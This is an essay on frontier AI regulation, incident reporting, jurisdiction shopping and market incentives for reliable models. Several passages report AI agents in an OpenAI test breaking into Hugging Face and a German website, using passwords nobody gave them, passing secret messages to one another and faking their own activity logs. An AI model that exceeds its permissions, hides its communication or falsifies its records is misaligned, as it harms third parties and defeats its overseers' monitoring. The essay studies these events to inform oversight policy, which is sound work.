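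New York's RAISE Act is similar but doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. They must also share the cost of running the office that oversees them. The statement covers owners and contacts, not whether the model is safe, so the requirement amounts to registration rather than approval. The office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the state's attorney general set up a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

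Illinois passed a third state law on frontier AI in mid-2026. Unlike the other two, it requires an audit by an independent third party, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Audits are still voluntary in California.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, though several bills are before Congress. China has required a security assessment and registration for many public AI services since August 2023, and its regulators said they had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign. But officials look mostly for forbidden content and misuse, and the 2023 rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they would not have covered an accident in an internal test.

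### What must developers report?

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Requests for information; no known fine |
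| California | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | An investigation of OpenAI; no known fine |
| New York | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None until 2027 |
| US federal | No general duty for frontier models | None | None | None |
| China | Serious cybersecurity incidents, under general rules | 4 hours for most network operators | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) under the Cybersecurity Law | Mostly over content and misuse |

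The deadlines in California and New York are reasonable, but they apply to very few events. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: someone steals or tampers with a model's weights and a person is hurt, a developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt, or a catastrophe happens. If an agent stole $900 million without injuring anyone, the theft would meet none of these three definitions, because financial damage counts as a catastrophe only above $1 billion.

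The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied these conditions to the Hugging Face break-in. They thought the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company. They were unsure about deception, because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The third condition looked hardest to meet, because the break-in did limited damage and injured no one.

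On August 10, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, outside investigators reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents had found the message board, and 700 had joined the attack. It is now much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive than it was when the official spoke. Developers should report incidents so that the authorities can find out how serious they were, but under California's law, a report isn't due until someone already knows most of that.

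American aviation rules, by contrast, require an airline to notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately if an aircraft's flight controls fail, even if the plane lands safely and nobody is hurt.

Europe did no better. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it. The EU's code does require companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, so a similar accident today would be harder to keep from the Commission.

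OpenAI disclosed the July break-in itself, but we can't rely on developers to always do so. Mission Local reports that in September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident the company hadn't disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. California's law didn't cover the May incident either, according to Mission Local.

A required report can be very short. California asks for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a brief description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The state keeps these reports confidential and will publish only anonymous totals. Confidentiality may make developers more willing to report, but their rivals can't learn much from anonymous totals.

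### Testers without powers

A regulator could make up for reports that lack detail by testing the models itself. The British and American governments both employ people who can do this, but they can test a model only if its developer agrees.

Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year. Its smaller American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the American center access to major new models before and after release. Neither body can demand access to a model, delay a release or fine a developer.

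These arrangements have still made products safer. In September 2025, OpenAI said the American centre had found a flaw that let an attacker take over a user's ChatGPT agent session, and that OpenAI had fixed it within one business day. The British institute had reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. Both bodies can also download open-weight models and test them without asking anyone.

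But outside investigators have to accept the company's conditions. METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, depended on OpenAI for access, just as the government institutes do. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to judge the effectiveness of the company's safeguards or the quality of its investigation. Their report was informative about what the agents did but contained almost nothing about what managers did. Leo Tasca found the same gap in official reports on shipping accidents.

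The state laws don't close this gap. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check whether developers comply and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At the August hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

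### Who shapes the rules?

California nearly had a much stronger law. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, and eight of the state's members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that its concerns were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it. His stated objection, a fair one, was that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for anything risky. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, left out both the audits and the shutdown requirement, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened that bill as well.

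New York's law also became weaker. In June 2025 legislators passed a version that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. The amended law has no such ban, and its highest fine is $3 million.

Since the break-in, OpenAI has asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI may well have learned from the accident, but it also has a commercial reason to want one familiar set of rules. MultiState notes that the company has endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a national standard.

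The AI industry now spends money on elections too. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have also given hundreds of thousands of dollars to the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills. Perrow thought safety improved when powerful interests opposed each other, as they do here. But much of the money on both sides comes from the AI industry, so candidates who want strict rules may come to depend on the companies those rules would restrain.

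Regulators and companies also draw on the same few experts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, advises California on how to carry out SB 53. One of its thirteen writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the state office that receives incident reports, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. None of this is improper, and the state needs people who understand the models, but an official may have to be hard on a company that they later work for.

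The federal government is trying to weaken state regulation. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House told Spangler that a patchwork of conflicting state laws would hurt American innovation. Complying with fifty different laws would be expensive, but the three frontier laws are nearly identical. California's would let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, though none exists yet.

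Trump's executive order can't override state laws; that would take Congress or a court. New York and Illinois both enacted their laws after he signed it, but it may still discourage states from going further. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, expects any binding safety requirement in California to face federal opposition.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

When the FAA approved the 737 MAX, it had the powers that most AI regulators lack. An airliner is too complicated for the agency to check every part, so American law lets it authorise some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. The FAA is supposed to keep the riskiest decisions for itself.

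A regulator has to know which decisions are risky. Boeing first described MCAS, the 737 MAX software that pushed the plane's nose down, as a minor aid for rare manoeuvres at high speed. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The software could also activate repeatedly. Key FAA officials who had accepted the milder version did not know how much it had changed, and the agency let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

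Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing pointed to the system's good record on a military tanker. That record was poor evidence that the MAX version was safe, because the design had changed. The tanker's version compared two sensors, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the controls. The MAX version relied on one sensor and kept pushing the nose down even when pilots pulled back.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. The FAA estimated afterwards that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people. Chinese and European regulators grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

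The response was then thorough. The FAA kept the aircraft on the ground for 20 months. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once, and pilots had to train for it in simulators after all. The FAA took back the job of checking each new MAX before delivery. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS, gave the FAA a say over which employees could act for it, and made it illegal to pressure them. Boeing evidently still had serious problems in January 2024, when a panel blew out of another MAX, but this time the FAA acted before anyone died. It grounded similar aircraft within a day and later limited Boeing's production.

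AI laws delegate much more to developers than the FAA delegated to Boeing. A frontier developer chooses the tests, runs them and writes the public summary. A model can also change after testing, as Boeing's MCAS software did. California requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but the developer defines "substantially" in its own framework. The FAA could take work back from Boeing because the work legally belonged to the FAA and it had engineers to do it, but an American AI regulator would first have to recruit engineers.

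### Would early rules fix the wrong standards?

Many people who accept all this still think detailed regulation would be a mistake. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can, so governments should begin by requiring transparency. A test written for last year's chatbots might be useless for today's agents, yet companies would keep spending time and money to pass it.

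There is good evidence for this worry. The EU has already had to postpone its requirements for high-risk systems. SB 53 is another example, because it defined dangerous incidents in advance and its definition missed the first major one.

But the objection applies much more to detailed standards than to powers to investigate and intervene. The FAA didn't need a rule about MCAS to ground the MAX. A regulator that could demand an agent's logs, send in investigators or suspend a test likewise wouldn't have to predict which capability will cause trouble next. Officials could use such powers clumsily or to favour one company, but courts and published reasons can limit that risk, as they do in aviation. Where the law needs detailed standards, Arnold and Llerena would let an agency revise them by regulation, so legislators don't have to pass a new law each time.

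Ziosi calls the choice between acting too early and acting too late an "evidence dilemma", and defends SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence that later rules will need. This plan is sensible if the evidence arrives, but California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents, due from January 2027, will not include the Hugging Face break-in unless the state changes its position on the threshold.

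## Can developers escape strict rules by choosing where to operate?

Shipowners can avoid a country's safety rules by registering their ships somewhere else, and Perrow listed the difficulty of international regulation as one reason shipping produces errors. An AI developer that found the rules in Europe or California too strict might likewise try to operate elsewhere.

### How flags of convenience work

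A ship flies a flag of convenience when its owner registers it in a country with which the owner has little connection, often for lower costs or lighter rules. SafeSeas' *Flags of convenience* (2020) explains that a ship's flag generally determines which laws apply to it, especially on the high seas.

The country that registers a ship, called its flag state, has the main duty to keep it safe. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires the flag state to have a surveyor examine the ship before registration and at intervals afterwards, make sure the crew is qualified, and hold an inquiry into serious accidents. Another country that suspects neglect may report it to the flag state, which then investigates. The convention also requires a "genuine link" between ship and flag state, but the UN Food and Agriculture Organization notes that international law has never defined the term.

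A Greek owner who thinks Greek rules cost too much can therefore register a ship in Liberia. The owner pays the Liberian registry a fee and can keep the same managers, routes and customers. The registry earns more by attracting more ships, so strict inspections could reduce its income. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, Greek owners controlled 5,124 ships at the start of 2025, but only 562 flew the Greek flag. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity, according to 2026 figures in UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport*. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, complains that registries often have their offices in big maritime centres far from the countries they represent, and that most of the money ends up in private bank accounts.

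But a foreign ship has to unload somewhere, and the country whose port it enters can inspect and detain it. This is called port state control. EMSA's *IMO legal framework* traces the growth of port state control to flags of convenience and to flag states that failed to enforce the rules.

According to IMO's *Port State Control*, inspectors begin with the ship's certificates. If they have clear grounds to doubt the certificates, or if the crew doesn't know essential procedures, they examine the ship in more detail and can hold it until the owner fixes the fault. They also aim to give a ship no "more favourable treatment" if its flag state hasn't signed a convention, so an owner gains little in port from choosing such a flag.

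Port authorities in the Paris MoU, an agreement covering Europe and the north Atlantic, carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained 688 ships (4.18% of inspections), according to Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non-compliance*. They also banned 19 ships from their ports (Paris MoU, 2026). The Paris MoU ranks flags by their detentions over three years and uses the rankings to help decide which ships look risky. A careless registry's customers can therefore lose time in port, which gives the registry some reason to improve.

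Port inspectors can't watch how a captain runs a ship at sea. According to a summary in the legal database i-law, a 2004 UN report concluded that port state control could not make up for flag states that neglect their duties.

### What can an AI developer move?

A shipowner can move a ship to another country's register by filing paperwork. An AI developer can choose separately where to incorporate, train its models, run the data centres that serve customers, base its staff, and release its products. Moving one of these helps the developer escape a law only if the law depends on where that activity takes place.

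| Law | What brings a developer under it | How a developer might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Putting a model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters | Stay out of the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Training a frontier model; the law has no explicit territorial limit | Unclear, but probably by cutting most ties with California |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developing, deploying or operating a model at least partly in New York | Keep the model out of New York |
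| US export controls | Giving foreigners access to controlled American technology | Difficult, because moving the technology abroad can itself count as an export |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Offering a service to the public in China | Don't offer it there |

The EU's AI Act works most like port state control. It also covers foreign companies when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. A developer that incorporated in Nevada, trained in Texas and employed nobody in Europe would still have to obey the Act to sell in the EU.

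It is less clear whether developers can escape American state laws by operating elsewhere. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that New York's territorial limit may protect its law from a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how much a state can burden interstate trade. California's law is broader as written and perhaps easier to challenge. But in 2023, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even if farmers had raised them in another state, so a state evidently has some power to set conditions for entering its market.

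Developers don't always comply with laws that apply to them. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found summaries from American companies such as Google and Anthropic, though researchers often came across the pages only by accident. These companies accept that a foreign law applies to them, but some developers have yet to publish a summary.

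A model can also do harm in a country without being sold there. When OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, the website's owner hadn't bought anything from OpenAI. A coastal state can sometimes detain a passing ship that has badly polluted its waters. German authorities could investigate OpenAI or take it to court, but they couldn't detain a model running on American servers. European regulators may have no equivalent of a port inspection for a model that a developer uses only inside its own company.

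### Have developers actually moved?

Developers have more often withheld products from strict markets than left those markets. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, at about 26% of its releases.

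GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Another nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The most common legal obstacle was data protection, especially the rules on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but this is a weak test of the Act because its rules for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study and were not yet enforceable.

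The UK has much the same data protection law as the EU, yet it had fewer delays. GovAI attributes the difference to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, developers were reacting to uncertainty as well as to strictness, and regulators can reduce uncertainty without lowering their standards.

The effect on Europeans was usually small. Claude 3 Opus was the highest-ranked model in the world when Anthropic kept its web app out of the EU for 71 days, but European programmers could build on the model from the start. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in either market.

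In a more serious case, Apple withheld its newest assistant, Siri AI, from iPhones and iPads in the EU in June 2026 and gave no release date, according to *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026). Apple said regulators had rejected every proposal it made under the Digital Markets Act. Because the Act is a competition law, the dispute is little evidence of whether safety rules drive products away.

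Developers treat strict American states similarly. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that Meta tells users in its AI terms not to upload images of people who live in Illinois or Texas without the legal authority to consent on their behalf. Texas has a reputation for light regulation but a strict law on biometric data, so a state's leniency on one matter may not extend to others.

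A company that withholds a product from Europe obeys the law and gives up the sales there. Europeans avoid the product's risks but miss its benefits, while users elsewhere get the same product, so the rule hasn't made it safer for them.

Developers choose data centre sites for reasons other than escaping strict rules. OpenAI uses a huge site in Abilene, Texas, where land and energy are plentiful, and xAI built one in Memphis, Tennessee, where it could start quickly in an empty factory. Neither state has an AI law like California's, but California's law doesn't depend on where a developer trains its models, so neither company escaped it by choosing these sites.

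Pollution rules may have mattered more. In 2025, xAI installed gas turbines for another data centre just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Regulators there treated the turbines as temporary equipment and let xAI run them without the usual air permits. This resembles a flag of convenience, although the rules concerned air quality, not the safety of AI models.

Developers do not always carry out threats to leave. In 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat within days. In September 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied having such plans, and the following month it promised the state's attorney general that it would stay.

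The best-known departures had little to do with AI safety. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, would move its headquarters from California to Texas, and called a California law about transgender pupils the "final straw". Around the end of 2025, Google's founders moved some of their personal companies out of California while the state was debating a tax on billionaires, but Google stayed.

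### The home country's hold on a developer

A Greek shipowner who dislikes a new Liberian rule can register the ship in Panama instead, but frontier AI developers have no such freedom. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign staff, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw no choice but to disable both models for everyone.

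The Next Web (2026) reported that before the government lifted the controls on June 30, the EU had to negotiate for access with the White House rather than with Anthropic. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Anthropic couldn't escape strict rules by registering in Panama. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that most of the world's advanced model development and large-scale computing power is in only a few countries. A developer that left the United States would need to move its staff and find new computing power, and the US government could try to block the export of its models.

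Frontier AI therefore has a far stronger "flag state", the United States, than shipping does. But the United States used its power for national security and still has no binding safety standards for frontier models, so its ability to stop a developer from leaving doesn't ensure that the developer is careful.

### Open-weight models don't need a port

Port state control works because ships have to enter ports, where inspectors can check them, but people can download an open-weight model without any inspection. In April 2025, Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use them directly. This gave law-abiding companies a reason not to use the models, but it couldn't stop anyone from passing on a copy.

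Regulators still have some ways to enforce their rules. The EU's law covers deployers in the EU, so a European bank can't avoid its duties by choosing a Chinese open-weight model. The EU can also fine a foreign developer, though a fine is less of a deterrent to a company with no sales or staff in Europe. Neither measure stops a criminal who runs an open-weight model at home.

How much this matters depends on how good open-weight models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated on December 3 that the best one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap in hacking and other cybersecurity skills.

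Suppose a strict law makes every closed model refuse to help with a certain kind of attack. If open-weight models are six months behind closed ones in hacking skills, an attacker may be able to get similar help from an open-weight model half a year later. The law gives software companies six valuable months to repair their systems, but its protection is temporary.

Both estimates are based on benchmark scores and leave out the stronger models that developers have not released. Epoch AI also made its estimate before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters in November. The gap in hacking skills may have changed since then, though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data.

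The country where a developer trains an open-weight model can act before the model is released. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and offer simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

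Because of the exemption, the government loses most of its control over AI technology once it is published. China's commerce ministry says one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse, and that most AI technology will stay freely exportable. If officials approve open releases easily, the controls will do little to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

### Do rules fall to the lowest standard?

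If developers could move as easily as ships, we would expect governments to compete for them by loosening rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford has described an opposite tendency, the "Brussels effect", in which companies that want to sell in a large, strict market often follow its rules everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making several.

Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, $4 billion of it in the EU. Complying with a safety rule costs it $200 million, and the changes reduce its sales elsewhere by 5%, or $800 million. Complying therefore costs $1 billion in total, but leaving would lose it $4 billion in sales. The developer should stay unless serving European customers is very expensive. A short delay costs less than leaving for good, since many customers will keep paying for the old model while they wait. This may be why developers have delayed products in Europe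 but not left.

The Brussels effect should be strongest for rules on training, because few developers would want to train a separate model for Europe. It should be weakest for rules on features that a company can switch off country by country, as Apple did with Siri AI.

Small companies have fewer options. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, while 60% had not. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) cites an estimate that complying with the EU's rules for high-risk AI costs €29,300 per system each year. That sum would be negligible for a frontier developer but could be significant for a start-up with several products.

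Governments have loosened some rules even though the large developers stayed. The EU postponed its high-risk requirements before they applied, and a study described in University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* calls the recent changes a "partial retreat". Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) warned that announcing strict rules and then delaying them would damage the EU's credibility as a global rule-setter. The EU delayed the requirements partly because of worries about competitiveness and partly because it had fallen behind in preparing the technical standards companies would need.

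Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York amended its law to closely match California's. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, one lawyer said the two laws might become a de facto national standard. But the amendments dropped New York's ban on the riskiest releases, so the shared standard is weaker than the law New York's legislators first passed.

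So far, frontier developers have had more success weakening rules where they already operate than escaping them by moving. A government that controls market access can stop a company from avoiding its laws, but the company can still lobby to change them.

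## Do business customers and insurers reward reliable AI?

Developers mostly stay in strict markets because they want the customers there, which should give those customers some power of their own. A company that buys AI can refuse an unreliable model, switch to another supplier, or ask for a warranty that promises payment if the product falls short. Insurers can charge careless companies more, inspect them, require precautions, or refuse to cover them. Perrow thought pressure from both customers and insurers was weak in shipping.

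### When do markets reward safety?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the conditions under which companies make safe products without anyone forcing them to. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They doubted that AI would fully meet these conditions, and the record since is mixed.

| Condition | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
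| Buyers can tell which product is safer | Partly; independent tests cover everyday errors better than rare dangers |
| Buyers prefer the safer product and act on it | Probably, when the errors cost them money |
| The company knows how safe its product is | Partly; OpenAI did not expect its models to break into Hugging Face |
| The people harmed are the buyers | Often, but bystanders can't punish a company by leaving it |

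Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market first, don't all cut their safety testing. They thought the most likely reason was that regulators, courts and customers penalise those companies for their failures. If so, competition can promote safety, but only for the kinds of failure that hurt the seller.

### How often do leading models guess?

AI models commonly fail by inventing answers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. In the test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the model can't search the web and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted.

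The "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and responds "I don't know" to the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%, although it answered only 20% of the questions wrongly.

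In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

These differences are very large, but a buyer also needs to know how many questions each model gets right. We can calculate this for three of the models from their published scores.

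| Model | Correct, per 1,000 questions | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 650 | About 175 | About 175 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | About 45 | About 375 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | About 20 | About 500 |

Opus 5.5 gave the most right answers, but it also gave almost four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. It would be the better choice only for customers who gain at least 1.7 times as much from a right answer as they lose from a wrong one. That might be true of someone looking for ideas to check later, but probably not of a pharmacist checking a dose.

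A low rate can also mean a model is of little use, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, has the lowest rate, at 1%. The test also allows no web searches, so a product that looks facts up may make fewer mistakes than these figures suggest.

Recent models from OpenAI and Google guess more than the ones before them. The guessing rate rose from 50% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 4% for Google's Argon to 11% for Carbon. Both newer models scored higher for overall ability.

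Over a longer period, factual reliability has improved a lot. Jackson and colleagues also scored models on a scale from −100 to 100 by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. The best model in late 2025 scored 4.8, and Carbon scored 54 in October 2026, though on a revised set of questions. Developers have evidently worked hard on this, as we would expect if customers care about it.

### Do companies buy the models that guess least?

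Developers rarely break down their sales by model, so it is hard to say whether the best-selling models are the most reliable. Sales from October would also be a poor test, because Google was then offering Argon and Carbon only to selected users. Most companies that wanted a model that seldom guesses could not have bought either.

Advertising hints at what buyers want. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes better professional work, coding and computer use at lower cost. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* offers to recommend a model based on the buyer's priorities for intelligence, speed and cost. Neither leads with how often a model guesses. This is weak evidence, since a company whose model often guesses has good reason to advertise something else.

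Buyers who rely on overall rankings will hardly notice the difference in guessing between Argon and Opus 5.5. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the hallucination rate makes up only 5% of a model's score on the firm's main index. Argon's far lower rate therefore gained it only about 2.3 points on Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 still finished eight points ahead, 58 to 50, in the October ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026).

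The index does reward other kinds of reliability. In a test of office tasks, an agent gets no credit for a task if it breaks a rule. In a coding test, one serious fault reduces the score for that task to zero. A developer that wants a high ranking therefore has some reason to make its agents careful.

Developers' own figures can confuse buyers. Fortune (2026) found that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, early archived versions of its announcement gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. By that evening the figure was 2%, and OpenAI kept changing it. The company said it had made fixes so that users could make meaningful comparisons. Artificial Analysis later used a different test and put the same model's rate at 50%. The two results don't contradict each other, but a buyer who saw only one would get a very misleading impression.

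A large company can avoid this problem by trying several models on its own work, but a small one will usually have to trust somebody else's test.

### Can customers make developers pay?

Companies can often replace an AI model that performs badly more easily than an airline can replace its aircraft. GitHub, for example, now sells a coding assistant that divides work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But when a product chooses the model for each task, the customer may not know which model made a mistake.

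Contracts usually give customers less protection. Software suppliers commonly limit what they owe a customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous year. Suppose a company pays $100,000 a year for an agent that destroys records worth $5 million. With this limit, the company could recover at most $100,000 and would bear the other $4.9 million itself. The supplier would worry about losing a customer that pays $100,000 a year rather than about the $5 million loss.

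Developers sometimes take on some of their customers' risk. In 2023, OpenAI promised to defend its business customers against copyright claims and pay the resulting costs. Customers had worried about such claims, so the promise made the product easier to sell. A similar promise about ordinary mistakes would give the developer a much stronger reason to prevent them, but it could be extremely expensive because models make so many.

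### What customers don't notice

Suppose a bank is choosing between two models. One makes slightly fewer mistakes when it summarises loan applications, and the other has much better safeguards against helping someone make a biological weapon. The bank will notice the difference in the summaries every day. Its staff will never ask about weapons, so the better safeguards are worth almost nothing to the bank, even if they are worth a lot to everyone else.

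Customers may even discourage such safeguards. A safeguard that blocks dangerous requests will also block some harmless ones, and a customer whose work it interrupts may switch to a model that blocks fewer requests.

Askell and colleagues describe a similar problem with facial recognition. Safeguards against misuse mainly protect the people whose faces are scanned, but someone else buys the system. A seller may therefore be unable to recover their cost, and Microsoft asked governments to require the safeguards of every company.

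Everyday reliability and public safety overlap. An agent that uses passwords nobody gave it might delete its owner's files or break into a stranger's website. Customers have good reason to demand that developers fix this fault, and bystanders will benefit too. But a company whose own agents worked well all summer lost nothing when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Customers are therefore likely to press developers hard to fix common errors, but much less hard to prevent rare, severe harm to other people.

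### Are insurers covering AI?

Insurers might reward reliable AI even when customers don't care about the harm a company does to others, because liability insurance pays for that harm.

*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most business insurance policies do not mention AI. This leaves the company and its insurer to argue, after an AI accident, about whether the policy covers it.

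Some American insurers are excluding AI from coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes Verisk's descriptions of them.

| Exclusion | What the policy no longer covers if generative AI causes it | A claim the insurer might refuse |
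|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation | A restaurant's chatbot wrongly says that a dish contains no nuts, and a customer falls ill |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury | A shop's AI-written advertisement defames a rival |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a company's products or finished work | A talking toy gives a child dangerous instructions |

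Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more and more insurers were filing with state regulators to use these exclusions. An insurer that files may not yet have added the wording to its policies, but she expected many to do so soon. By November, AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

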